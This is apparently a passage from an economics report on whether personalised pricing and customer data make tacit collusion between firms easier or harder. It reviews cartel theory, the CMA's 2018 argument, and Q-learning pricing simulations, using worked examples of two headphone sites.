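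The 2022 version treats a firm that has lost the price-sensitive customers as selling nothing, although by its own assumptions the loyal customers would still buy. A firm that sold only to its loyal customers would know that demand was normal and that its rival had cheated. Hidden prices may therefore protect firms that cheat less than the model implies.

The model also differs from personalised pricing because each firm charges all its customers the same price, and the forecasts are of total demand, not what a particular customer wants. Models of targeted deviations, where firms know something about each customer, raise separate issues. Rasch's *Demand forecasting and collusive pricing with hidden actions*, a summary of a more general version, presents the U-shape as the result of one application, with promotions. The two opposing effects probably hold more generally than the U-shape does.

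Other models also find that better information about demand can undermine collusion. Miklós-Thal and Tucker, in a different paper also called *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019), found that forecasts let colluding firms fit their prices to demand, but that a forecast of high demand makes undercutting more tempting. In *How Demand Information Can Destabilize a Cartel*, firms that learn demand is weak can avoid a price war when nobody has cheated, but this also weakens the threat that deters cheating. If B always attributes poor sales in a slow week to weak demand, A can cheat in slow weeks without being punished. Better data since 2018 has probably made secret discounts easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to deter.

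### Cartels that chose to know less

In the 1990s, members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around at their meetings in Italy. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so they all learned the total without revealing their individual figures. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) offers a possible reason why firms already breaking the law would still hide their sales from each other. Information about rivals helps a firm detect cheating and can help a cartel set the right prices, but it also helps each firm plan its own cheating, so transparency does not always help collusion.

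Suppose firm A agrees to sell only in the north and firm B only in the south, and each can supply its own region more cheaply than the other can. Each charges the monopoly price in its own region and adjusts it to local demand. If A can see B's prices and sales, it can tell when demand in the south is strong, so it knows when to break the agreement by selling there and what price to charge. Without that information, A has to guess, which makes breaking the agreement less profitable. The agreement can therefore hold even if the firms care less about future profits.

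Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under certain conditions, giving firms more information never makes this kind of collusion easier and can make it harder. A firm must always be able to tell when a rival has entered its home market. It must not need information from other markets to set the best price in its own. Firms must know each other's costs, which lets them punish a deviator as harshly as possible, and there are some technical restrictions on what they can infer from the signals they receive. (A variant of the result instead assumes that firms know nothing about each other's costs and never quote a price below their own.)

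The result changes if these conditions fail. In an example where firms sometimes miss an invasion, more transparency helps them both detect invasions and plan them, and collusion is easiest at an intermediate level of transparency. Transparency helps collusion, as is usually thought, when the firms can all see the state of demand and costs and act only on information they share. It can also hurt collusion when demand and costs never change, but the proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149.

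Historical evidence suggests that cartels whose members see only total sales may be more likely to divide up markets. Members of a European cartel in copper plumbing tubes at first shared their individual sales figures, but from 1998 they received only totals from a statistical bureau. They also had a "market leader" for each territory. Of the four cartels that Sugaya and Wolitzky identify as pooling figures in this way, three also divided up home markets, compared with ten of twenty others. They call this evidence weak, and note that firms might just be more willing to report their sales if nobody else will see them.

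Under this theory, if every customer has a regular supplier, B needs to know when A takes one of B's customers, but not what A charges its own. Both firms could then charge personalised prices in private, and the secrecy might even protect the arrangement, because A could not tell which of B's customers were paying the most. Stigler thought that assigning each buyer to one seller was almost as effective against secret price cuts as fixing market shares, though impractical where customers come and go.

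The CMA's premise is weaker for subscriptions than for one-off purchases, because a broadband company knows when a subscriber cancels, while a headphone site may never learn that a shopper considered buying from it. But the cartels in these examples were explicit, and it is not obvious how firms would divide up customers without talking to each other.

### Looking for the discount

A firm that suspects secret discounts can also search for them. In one of the academic tests that the CMA reviewed in 2018, Mikians and colleagues (2012) trained browser profiles for a week by visiting sites that wealthy or budget-conscious people tend to visit, with tracking switched on. Retail sites then showed the wealthy profiles more expensive hotels and tickets, but the price of each product was the same for both groups. B could test A's prices in the same way, and could also buy a few items to see whether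 A then sent vouchers.

A rival would have to request all the prices at the same moment to distinguish a personalised discount from an ordinary price change. The Austrian Chamber of Labour compared prices on different devices in 2017 and found differences, mostly for travel, but the CMA suspected that at least some of them were due to dynamic pricing.

A firm can hide a discount more easily from a rival's false profiles than from real customers. Hannak and colleagues (2014) recruited shoppers in the United States and sent their searches through a server that made an identical search without their cookies at the same time. Several sites showed the shoppers different prices from those the server received, for between 0.5% and 3.6% of products. The method could not show why a shopper got a particular price, so the researchers created test accounts to find out, but a rival may not need to know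 why. If A sends vouchers to 5% of B's customers and B pays 50 of its customers, chosen at random, to share the offers they receive, the chance that at least one of them has a voucher is 92%, compared with 2% in the earlier calculation. B would still have to distinguish cheating from discounts that the collusive prices allow.

Rivals can sometimes easily find discounts aimed at their customers. The CMA gives an anecdotal example from the shirt retailer TM Lewin. Shirts that often cost £39.95 on its website appeared to cost £22.50 or £19.50 if a shopper searched for a competitor, Charles Tyrwhitt, and clicked on TM Lewin's advertisement. Anyone at Charles Tyrwhitt could have found the discount by searching for their own company and clicking on the same advertisement.

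Customers may report a discount themselves if they hope the other firm will match it. But Stigler argued that buyers often invent offers to see what a seller will do, and that they learn to keep quiet if the lower price disappears whenever they mention it. A screenshot of a voucher is easy to fake. B could ask to see the offer live in the customer's account, but not every customer would agree.

Shopping agents, software that looks for deals on a customer's behalf, could hinder or help collusion. The CMA asked whether customers could use them to request secret offers and so undermine it. But an agent that shows A's offer to B to get a better one also reveals A's pricing to B. A company that ran agents for thousands of customers would have a good record of both firms' private prices, which raises the same issue as sharing data through a common supplier.

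Most of these tests are old, and both targeting and the software that could imitate customers have improved since. In 2021 the CMA still described personalisation as difficult for consumers or others to detect. But a rival can also look for signs of a secret discount in its own sales figures. Secret discounts can make tacit collusion fragile, especially where sales fluctuate unpredictably or any of several firms could have caused a fall in sales. The CMA went too far in supposing that firms could not detect and punish these discounts without shared information.

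### Whether easy comparison stops personalisation

The CMA also argued that the transparency that helps firms collude makes it hard for them to personalise prices. But hotel booking sites have charged customers different prices even though people can compare the sites in a few minutes. Hannak and colleagues found that Cheaptickets and Orbitz charged logged-in members less for some hotels, and that Travelocity charged less to people using Apple's mobile devices. The member discounts the CMA found in 2017 were on Expedia, which took up to 11% off some hotels and advertised the offer even to people who had not logged in.

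These are mild forms of personalisation, though. Rivals could collude on an advertised member price or a student discount almost as easily as on an ordinary price.

Vouchers are a better challenge to the CMA's claim. A retailer can't easily charge a customer more than the public price, because she can see that price elsewhere or log out and check. Comparing prices does much less to prevent a private discount, such as site A's emailed voucher, because comparison sites show only the list price. The CMA avoided very well-known products in its tests because it thought retailers might not personalise prices that customers already knew. But a retailer could keep the list price of such a product the same for everyone and personalise the vouchers.

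## Does targeting customers make cheating more tempting?

Economists who ask whether targeting undermines collusion usually assume that each firm sees all of its rival's prices at the end of every period. This rules out secret discounts, so collusion depends only on what a firm gains by cheating and what it loses afterwards. Customer data can change three profits in this calculation.

Targeting customers raises the profit from cheating, because a firm can cut prices only for its rival's customers and keep charging its own customers the full price. It may also raise the profit from colluding, because the firms can charge each customer closer to the most that customer would pay. And it often lowers the profit firms earn after collusion breaks down, because each firm then uses its data to go after the other's customers. The first effect makes collusion harder to sustain, while the other two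 make it easier.

Data raises the critical discount factor, (D − C)/(D − N), if it increases the one-off gain from cheating by a larger percentage than it increases the loss in each later period.

### When each firm has loyal customers

Suppose the two sites now sell different brands of headphones, which still cost them £40 a pair. Of a hundred customers a day, half prefer A's brand and half prefer B's. A customer with no preference would pay £100 for either. The keenest fan of A's brand would pay £120 for it and only £80 for B's, the keenest fan of B's brand would pay the reverse, and everyone else is spread evenly in between. This is Helfrich and Herweg's model with specific numbers. They write v for what an indifferent customer would pay, c for the cost, and ρθ̄ for how far the keenest fan's valuation lies above or below v. In units of £20, ρθ̄ is 1 and v − c is 3.

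If the law makes each site charge everyone the same price, competing sites charge £80 and colluding sites charge £100. A site that cheats on the collusion earns the most by charging £90. It wins a quarter of its rival's fans but gives a £10 discount to fifty people who would have bought from it anyway, so it makes only £125 more that day than it would by colluding.

Now suppose each site knows which brand every customer prefers, though not how strongly. Colluding sites still charge everyone £100. A cheat also keeps charging its own fans £100, but offers £70 to the other site's fans. Three-quarters of them accept, which brings in an extra £1,125. Competition is fiercer as well. Each competing site charges its own fans about £67 and the other site's fans about £53, and a third of customers end up with the brand they like less. These are the daily profits for each site, with the model's own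 units in brackets:

| | One price for everyone | Prices by preferred brand |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | £2,000 (1) | £1,111 (0.556) |
| Colluding | £3,000 (1.5) | £3,000 (1.5) |
| Cheating | £3,125 (1.5625) | £4,125 (2.0625) |
| Critical discount factor | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Targeting makes the gain from cheating nine times as large. The daily loss once collusion ends also grows, but only from £1,000 to £1,889. Each taken alone, the fall in competitive profit would lower the critical discount factor to 0.06, and the rise in deviation profit would raise it to 0.53. Helfrich and Herweg prove that targeting raises the critical discount factor whenever v − c is between two and four times ρθ̄. In the headphone example, this condition holds when an indifferent customer would pay between £80 and £120.

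They get the same result if the data shows how sensitive customers are to price, rather than which brand they prefer. Both firms then want to charge the same people less, so targeting raises competitive profits, and nothing offsets the stronger temptation to cheat. The threshold can rise only slightly, though. If the keenest fans would pay £30 extra for their favourite brand in one half of the market and £50 extra in the other, the formulas give a threshold of 0.13 without targeting and 0.17 with it. At least on these numbers, knowing which brand customers prefer helps a cheat much more than knowing how sensitive they are to price.

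Helfrich and Herweg point out two restrictions in the model. Colluding firms charge both groups the same price, so customer data never raises collusive profit, which removes one of the three effects. The model also excludes brands so similar that a cheating firm would take the whole market. In addition, the single-price case assumes that a ban on price discrimination binds cheating firms as well as colluding ones, but a firm that ignores a cartel agreement might ignore the ban too.

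### The case that fiercer competition helps collusion

Gehrig and Stenbacka conjectured the opposite in 2005, in a passage that Helfrich and Herweg quote. They argued that firms that can discriminate should be able to sustain collusion at lower discount factors, because price discrimination makes competition more intense. They were right that targeting gives a headphone site more to lose if collusion breaks down. But they left out a cheating firm's ability to discriminate, which always matters more in Helfrich and Herweg's model.

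It also relies on firms punishing a cheat only by going back to competing. If they could punish more harshly, for example by driving the cheat's profits down to zero, fierce competition would not make the punishment any harsher. In the headphone example, the thresholds would then be 0.04 with a single price and 0.27 with targeting, so the gap would remain.

Other assumptions can reverse the result. In *Spatial pricing and collusion*, Heywood, Li and Ye (2021) let firms choose their locations, which in such models can also represent how similar their products are. Price discrimination made collusion easier than uniform pricing did when two firms colluded, with or without a third firm in the market, but not when all three colluded. They conclude that an authority cannot judge how likely collusion is from the presence of price discrimination alone.

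Two sites that check each other's prices every day would easily meet either threshold, 0.11 or 0.37. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a threshold of 0.37 would rule out collusion only if a site took about twenty years to respond to a price cut. Firms may care less about the future than interest rates suggest, because managers move on and products go out of date, but probably not that much less. So when prices are visible, targeting makes collusion less secure without necessarily ending it.

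Targeting probably does more damage to collusion when prices are hidden. By the earlier detection calculation, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no false alarms, collusion lasts only if the chance of catching a cheat in each period is at least 1.4% when everyone pays the same price, and at least 6.6% when the sites can target each other's fans. Customer data makes cheating more profitable, so the firms need better monitoring, but their monitoring is likely to be worse because the data also makes cheating harder to see.

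### Knowing more about each customer

With better data, firms can divide customers into more than two segments. Liu and Serfes (2007), in *Market segmentation and collusive behavior*, studied this case and found that collusion becomes more difficult as the segments get finer. Colombo (2009), in *Product differentiation, price discrimination and collusion*, explains that better information in Liu and Serfes's model raises collusive profits and makes the punishment harsher, but also makes deviation more profitable, and that this last effect is the strongest.

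The headphone example shows the same pattern if each site knows exactly what every customer would pay for either brand. Colluding sites then charge each fan the full value of their favourite brand, £110 on average, and make £3,500 each. A cheat can also sell to all of its rival's fans, at £90 on average, for another £2,500 and a total of £6,000. Competing sites make only £1,000 each, because a fan will pay no more than the rival's price plus the extra value they place on their favourite brand. The critical discount factor is 2,500/(6,000 − 1,000), or 0.5, compared with 0.11 with no data and 0.37 when the sites knew only which brand each customer preferred.

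Colombo proves that with perfect information the threshold is 0.5 however similar or different the products are, because the one-off gain from cheating equals the loss in each later period. When A cheats, it earns from each of B's fans what that fan would pay for A's brand, less the cost. When collusion then breaks down, B's brand is on offer at cost, so A loses on each of its own fans what that fan would pay for B's brand, less the cost. These two amounts are equal because the firms are symmetric.

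Surprisingly, collusion on personalised prices has the lowest threshold in this comparison. Colombo assumes that firms have customer data and can use it to cheat on any agreement, then compares three agreements. The threshold is 0.5 if firms agree on a personalised price for each customer, between 0.5 and 0.67 if they agree on one price for everybody, and 0.67 if they agree only to stop personalising prices and otherwise compete. Competing firms could want this last agreement because each has a reason to personalise even though both would earn more if neither did, a result associated with Thisse and Vives. Colombo lists European cartel cases of each kind. For example, the pre-insulated pipes cartel agreed prices that differed between customers, while the members of a shipping agreement on Far East trade agreed not to discriminate.

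Some of Colombo's figures for a single agreed price are too high, because the formula has the cheat charging some of its loyal customers more than they would pay. Correcting this in the headphone example, so that no customer pays more than the headphones are worth to them, leaves the order the same. If the sites could target perfectly but agreed to charge everyone £100, a cheat would again gain £2,500, but it would lose only £2,000 a day afterwards, because colluding at a single price is less profitable. The threshold would be 0.56, compared with 0.67 if the sites agreed only not to personalise.

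Sites that cannot target customers will find it easier to collude than sites that can. But once both sites have good data, colluding on a single price is no safer from cheating than colluding on personalised prices, and in this example it is less safe. This is a problem for Ezrachi and Stucke's account, in which firms collude on a posted price while holding the data to undercut it privately. It also means that the CMA's objection to many prices has to rest on the difficulty of agreeing and monitoring them, because on incentives alone, firms with perfect data would prefer many prices to one.

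*Price Discrimination-Driven Algorithmic Collusion* argues that if firms gain enough from discriminating together, they may no longer be tempted to undercut each other and would need only to coordinate. In Colombo's model the temptation remains, because the same data that lets A charge its own fans more also lets it charge B's fans more when it cheats. The gain from cheating is still £2,500 a day, though patient firms would resist it. The temptation would disappear only if something stopped A from selling to B's customers, and a platform that set both firms' prices might do so.

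### Predictions that are often wrong

Firms rarely know for certain which brand a customer prefers. Peiseler (2018), in *Essays on Competition Economics*, gives the example of Target, a US retailer whose software predicted which customers were pregnant. Target kept sending pregnancy-related mail to some women for months after they had miscarried.

Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar (2022), in *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, extended the theory to cover such mistakes. In their model, each firm gets a private signal of which brand a customer prefers. The signal is right with probability σ, which ranges from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. They found that better signals make collusion easier to sustain up to a certain accuracy, and harder beyond it.

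Peiseler's thesis contains an earlier version with the full working. A cheat with poor data makes two kinds of mistake. It offers discounts to its own fans, who would have paid the full price, and it quotes high prices to its rival's fans, who would have switched for a discount. It therefore keeps its two prices close together, and a slightly better signal adds almost nothing to its profit. Competing firms also make these mistakes, but for them even a small improvement matters. Each becomes a little more aggressive towards the other's fans, and each has to cut prices to its own fans in response. A firm's competitive profit per customer in the market is

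τ(1 + 4σ²)/(2σ(1 + 2σ)²),

where τ is the extra amount that the keenest fan would pay for their favourite brand. Starting from a coin toss, each extra percentage point of accuracy cuts this profit by about 2%, while the profit from cheating hardly moves.

The headphone example fits this model exactly, with τ equal to £40. If the signals are right 53% of the time, competitive profit falls from £2,000 to £1,888, while the profit from cheating rises only from £3,125 to £3,132. The critical discount factor therefore drops slightly, from 0.111 to 0.106. At 60%, however, a cheat is confident enough to charge the full £100 to customers it takes for its own fans and £83 to the rest. It then gains £208 from cheating, compared with £125 without targeting, and the critical discount factor rises to 0.14.

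Collusion benefits from better data over a wider range when the brands are closer substitutes. The table uses Peiseler's formulas to compare the original example with one in which the keenest fan would pay only about £13 extra for their favourite:

| Signals correct | Keenest fan pays £40 extra | Keenest fan pays £13 extra |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
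| 80% | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.47 |

When brands are this similar, a firm that cheats can take the whole market by cutting its price by about £13 for everyone. It has no reason to use its predictions about customers until they are right about 71% of the time. Below that accuracy, better data only makes competition fiercer after collusion breaks down, so the threshold falls. The threshold returns to its starting level only when accuracy reaches about 84%.

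Peiseler and colleagues present their finding as a correction to Helfrich and Herweg because it means that a ban on price discrimination could help prevent collusion where predictions are poor. They are right about the direction of the effect, but it looks weak. In both columns the threshold falls by at most about 0.02 before rising, which would change the outcome only for firms already close to the threshold. In the first column, the later increase is more than ten times the fall.

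Firms usually know more about their own customers than about their rivals'. The thesis also finds that if a firm recognises its own fans more reliably than its rival's, collusion is harder to sustain than if it recognised both groups equally well, whether at the higher or the lower level of accuracy. A firm that is good at spotting its own fans can charge them more, and one that is bad at spotting its rival's fans poaches less aggressively. Competition after collusion breaks down is therefore milder, so the threat of it does less to deter cheating.

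The two firms' signals may also tend to agree, perhaps because both firms bought data from the same source or use similar algorithms. This makes collusion easier because the firms compete harder for fans once collusion ends, while a firm that cheats gains no more than it would if the signals didn't agree. Its rival is charging everyone the collusive price, whatever the rival's own signal shows.

As τ gets closer to zero, both the single-price threshold and the perfect-information threshold approach 0.5, the figure for two sites selling identical headphones. When the products are identical, a tiny price cut for everyone already wins the whole market, so a site that cheats gains nothing from knowing who prefers which brand.

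### Forecasting demand and predicting customers

Sellers of identical products can still learn how much each customer would pay. Customers have no favourite seller in this case, so the temptation to cheat has to come from something other than poaching a rival's loyal customers. The closest model is Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), although it deals with forecasts of demand across the whole market rather than of what each customer would pay.

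*AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2024) models sellers who face demand that goes up and down at random. Before setting prices, the sellers receive data that helps them predict demand, and they can see each other's past prices. A price cut gains a seller more when demand is strong, but the punishment, the loss of ordinary profits in future periods, is no greater than usual. A seller who can accurately forecast strong demand therefore knows when cheating would be most profitable. Very patient sellers can resist this temptation. If forecasts are too accurate, sellers with intermediate patience cannot keep to the monopoly price when they expect strong demand, and have to agree on a lower one.

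Fitting prices more closely to demand can help or hurt consumers. Better forecasts lower prices in slack periods if sellers would otherwise have charged a high price all the time, and raise prices in busy periods if they would otherwise have charged a low one. In either case, the stronger temptation to cheat helps consumers.

How far this applies to predictions about individual customers depends on how many customers the firms price at once. The following example is this report's, not Miklós-Thal and Tucker's. Two identical sellers have no costs and see each other's prices after every period. The most each customer would pay is either 10 or 4, with equal probability, and colluding sellers share the expected profit equally.

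Suppose first that one customer arrives in each period. If the sellers can't predict what the customer will pay, they do best to charge 10 and make a sale half the time, so each expects to earn 2.5. A seller that cheats expects to earn 5. It gains 2.5 in that period and loses 2.5 in each later period, so the critical discount factor is 0.5.

With perfect prediction, the sellers charge 10 to one type of customer and 4 to the other, and make 3.5 each on average. When a customer worth 10 arrives, a cheat gets 10 instead of an expected 5. It then loses 3.5 in every later period. Collusion holds only if

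5 ≤ 3.5δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 5/8.5, or about 0.59.

Less patient sellers would have to charge the better customers less. With a discount factor of 0.52, they could charge a customer worth 10 at most about 4.7. Their joint profit would be about 4.4 per period, less than the 5 they would make if neither had the prediction software.

If many customers arrive in each period, about half of them are worth 10 every time. A cheat gains 3.5 per customer once and loses 3.5 per customer in each later period, so the threshold stays at 0.5. Some periods will be unusually good, but they make little difference. If 60 out of 100 customers were worth 10, the threshold for that period would be 0.52.

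Predicting what individual customers will pay therefore tempts sellers to cheat mainly where customers are few and large, such as companies buying equipment for their whole staff. The sales must also be far enough apart for the discount factor between them to be low. If a shopper arrives every few minutes, and each site sees the other's price before the next one comes, the discount factor is close to 1, well above the 0.59 threshold for collusion. A website that prices thousands of visitors a day has little extra temptation to cheat in either version. Swings in demand that affect all customers do not average out, so both headphone sites would be more tempted to cheat just before Christmas, however many customers they had.

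When products are identical and there are many customers, knowing what customers will pay raises the profits from colluding and from cheating in the same proportion, so collusion becomes more lucrative but no less stable. Knowing which seller customers prefer, however, gives a cheating firm an advantage that colluding firms do not share. A firm's purchase records probably reveal both kinds of information, and the CMA did not distinguish between them in its 2018 argument.

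Miklós-Thal and Tucker's result also requires the sellers to see the forecasts. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) suppose instead that an intermediary observes demand and decides what to tell the sellers. In their basic model, where products are identical, the intermediary does best for the sellers by reporting demand accurately when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise revealing only that it is above the cutoff. The sellers then can't tell when cheating would gain them the most, so they can keep prices higher than if they saw demand themselves.

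## What learning algorithms do when they can tell customers apart

The firms in these models understand their market and work out the best strategy in advance. Software that learns by trial and error starts with almost no information about the market, and it can settle on a price that a well-informed firm would abandon at once. It may therefore respond to customer data quite differently.

### How Q-learning sets a price

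Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each cell holds the total profit the software expects to follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted. The software repeats four steps:

1. It finds the row for the current situation, for instance that both headphone sites charged £100 yesterday.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, or occasionally a random one.
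3. It records the day's profit and the new situation.
4. It adjusts the estimate for the price it has just charged, using the formula

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how far one day's result moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, the discount factor, δ, is 0.95, and site A's estimate for charging £100 again is £20,000, the highest in its row. Both sites charge £100, A makes £1,500, and the situation stays the same. The new estimate is 0.9 × £20,000 + 0.1 × (£1,500 + £19,000), or £20,050. If this happened every day, the estimate would gradually approach £30,000, the discounted value of making £1,500 a day for ever.

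No other cell changes, so the software learns nothing new about a price until it charges that price, and what it learns then depends on what its rival was charging at the time. Under fairly mild conditions, a single seller in a stable market will eventually find the best policy this way, but there is no such guarantee with two learning sellers, because each keeps changing the market that the other is learning about.

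### Learned punishments with one price for everyone

The best-known experiment on collusion between learning algorithms is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning programs sold slightly different products, charged all customers the same price, and could see both prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, each program had to distinguish 225 situations and learn a value for each price in each situation, or 3,375 values in all. Their profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In about half the sessions with plenty of experimentation, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy, given the other's.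 Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit.

The programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is almost a century if prices change once an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reduced this to about 50,000 periods, or six years, with a newer method called soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks to estimate profits over a continuous range of prices, so the software can use the result of charging £90 to improve its estimate for £89. Profits were lower than with Q-learning, on average about 30% of the way to the monopoly level. In 36% of tests, a program that undercut its rival for one period did not profit from doing so.

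That 36% is weaker evidence of collusion than it sounds. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of the tested cuts were already unprofitable. Frick did find a clear pattern of punishment and recovery in the sessions that passed the test at the end. In the others, undercutting was usually profitable, but typically by only a few hundredths of a percent. Another modern algorithm that Frick tried charged a high price whatever its rival did, which raised profits more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices change hourly.

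In both studies, each program could see its rival's price, which personalised pricing would prevent. But programs may not need perfect visibility to learn to collude. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites a later experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs colluded even though they could not monitor each other perfectly or observe shocks to demand.

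Software can also collude when it has good data on total demand. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning sellers with data on whether demand was strong or weak still kept prices above the competitive level. Patient sellers made less than they would have with fixed demand, and impatient ones made more. At some levels of patience, the sellers lowered prices in booms and kept them fairly high in downturns, much as Miklós-Thal and Tucker's theory suggests.

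### Giving the software customer data

Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, tested what happens when Q-learning programs have information about each customer. Two sellers offer identical products to one buyer per period. The most the buyer will pay is a whole number from 5 to 20, with each of the 16 values equally likely. Before setting a price, each seller's program receives a label that can narrow down the buyer's value. The labels range from uninformative, where every buyer has the same one, to fully informative, where each value has its own.

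The programs don't store past prices, so neither can reward or punish the other. Rational sellers in this position would undercut each other until they made no profit, however much they knew about the buyer. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the results with a collusion index, on which 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a monopolist with the same data.

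*Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024), the paper's first version, reports an index of 0.74 when neither program knew anything about the buyer and 0.26 when both knew the buyer's exact value. The direction of the result did not change when Xu and colleagues halved or doubled the learning rate, or when they gave the programs the same amount of experimentation per cell. The second check is important because more labels mean a bigger table to fill in.

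It would be natural to conclude that personalised prices make sellers compete harder. But two further experiments, in which every buyer was worth exactly 10, point to a different explanation:

| What buyers will pay | Labels the programs see | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | The same label for everyone | 0.74 |
| Always 10 | The same label for everyone | 0.61 |
| Always 10 | Four meaningless labels | 0.39 |
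| 5 to 20 | A separate label for each value | 0.26 |

Sorting identical buyers into four meaningless groups lowered the index by about a third. Xu and colleagues attribute 73% of the index's fall, from 0.74 to 0.26, to buyers having separate labels, which split one learning problem into several that affect each other. They attribute the other 27% to the programs no longer being uncertain about what buyers would pay.

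A lower index does not always mean lower profits, because better data also raises the profit a monopolist could make. If costs are zero and prices are whole numbers, a monopolist who knows nothing about the buyer earns about 6.9 per period. One who knows whether the buyer's value is in the upper or lower half of the range earns about 9.1, and one who knows the exact value earns 12.5. In the simulations, the sellers' combined profit rose when both programs knew which half the buyer was in, then fell as the data became more precise. With exact data, the index was 0.26, which implies a combined profit of roughly 3.3, compared with 5.1 when neither program had any data. Consumers did best when both sellers knew exactly what each buyer would pay.

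The benefit was uneven, though. When both programs had the same data, they tended to compete hard for buyers who would pay little and keep prices high for those who would pay more. If headphone sites used software like this, keen customers would pay more partly because they valued the headphones more and partly because the sites competed less for them.

The products in these simulations are identical, so the labels show what a buyer will pay but not which seller the buyer prefers. In the earlier models, data on that preference helped a cheating firm most. For rational firms with many customers, knowing only what each customer would pay left collusion about as stable as before. With learning programs, the same kind of data eventually made high prices harder to reach.

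### When one seller knows more than the other

Xu and colleagues also gave one program every buyer's exact value and varied what the other could see. The index was 0.26 when the second program also had exact data and 0.34 when it had none. They conclude that unequal information increases collusion, but the effect depends on the starting point. If neither program has data and one then gets exact data, the index falls from 0.74 to 0.34.

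The better-informed program quoted some high-value buyers a price above its rival's, and so lost them. In one session, these were the buyers who valued the product at 15, 18, 19 and 20. It offered the remaining buyers prices well below both its rival's price and the most they would have paid. Xu and colleagues call this strategy "bait and restrained exploit". The rival, which had to charge everyone the same price, earned a lot from the high-value buyers it won. If it tried a slightly lower price, it earned less from them and still couldn't win the others, so it kept its price high.

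Suppose site A can identify reluctant headphone buyers and site B cannot. A might charge reluctant buyers £50 and keen buyers £105, while B charges everyone £100. A then sells to the reluctant buyers and B to the keen ones, and B would gain nothing by dropping its price to £90. A human manager at A would soon notice that charging keen buyers £99 would win them too.

The seller with less data earned about as much as its rival, and more when it had no data at all. Xu and colleagues write that the better-informed program uses this strategy to "teach" the other to collude. That is probably an overinterpretation, because a program with no memory of past prices can hardly be planning to influence its rival. The pattern may last only because neither program's experiments disturb it.

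The paper's December 2025 revision has a different emphasis. According to the 2024 abstract, sellers who fed their software too much data would weaken collusion and lower their profits. The new abstract leaves this out and describes tacit collusion in which the programs divide up the market. Each takes some groups of customers at high prices, and both compete hard for the rest. The revised paper recommends close monitoring of how firms select their data, because consumers can end up with the worst outcome even if nobody coordinates. The two accounts are compatible, since sellers can divide up the most valuable customers while competing more on average, but the newer one gives less reason to hope that personalisation will prevent collusion.

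### High prices that nobody enforces

Xu and colleagues trace the high prices to a failure to learn. Suppose A charges £80 for the headphones and makes every sale. B's estimates of what its own prices earn fall until £75 looks best, and then A starts losing sales and looks for a lower price. If this carried on, as in ordinary competition, both would end up near £40. But B's estimate for £75 may have been too high. As B charges £75, the estimate drops towards what that price really earns, and B may give it up even though it was winning every customer. Both programs then try other prices until they happen to choose the same high one at the same time. They split the sales, the profit confirms their estimates, and by then they have almost stopped experimenting.

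When customers are labelled, this process in one group affects the others. The estimate for a price includes the profit expected from the next buyer, who may belong to a different group. Strong competition for one group therefore lowers the estimates for prices offered to another, which can interrupt the undercutting there. Xu and colleagues found that sessions with strong competition for some groups tended to have higher prices for the rest.

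Even simpler software can make the same mistake. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied "bandit" algorithms, which track the average profit from each of their own prices and use no information about their rivals. Suppose each headphone site can charge only £100 or £60. If both charge £100, they make £1,500 each, and if both charge £60, £1,000 each. If only one charges £60, it makes £2,000 and the other makes nothing. Two identical programs that follow the same fixed procedure will always try the same price on the same day. Neither ever undercuts the other, so neither records the £2,000. Each records £1,500 for £100 and £1,000 for £60, and both settle on £100. If they chose prices at random and independently, £100 would average £750 and £60 would average £1,500.

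Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical programs that never use randomness always end up at the high price. Programs that keep experimenting at random never stay there in the long run, while programs that gradually stop experimenting sometimes do. High prices can also last when programs do see their rivals' prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that independent Q-learning sellers have some chance of permanently locking in prices above the competitive level.

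None of this is collusion in Harrington's sense unless the software rewards high prices and punishes cuts. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes a growing view among researchers that high algorithmic prices should be distinguished from collusion, though it uses "algorithmic collusion" for both. The distinction matters for the CMA's argument about secret cuts because the programs simulated by Xu and colleagues, and by Douglas and colleagues, do not look at rivals' past prices, so hiding those prices would change nothing. The CMA may be right that collusion is harder when firms cannot detect each other's price cuts, but customers could still face high personalised prices.

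High prices of this kind are vulnerable in a different way, because nobody punishes a seller for undercutting and any seller who spots the opportunity can take it. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compared sellers who include rivals' prices in their estimates of demand with sellers who ignore them. When all the sellers ignored their rivals and experimented too little, prices could settle almost anywhere. Three runs of the same simulation ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between. Sellers who took account of rivals' prices earned more than those who did not, and their presence brought the market to the competitive price.

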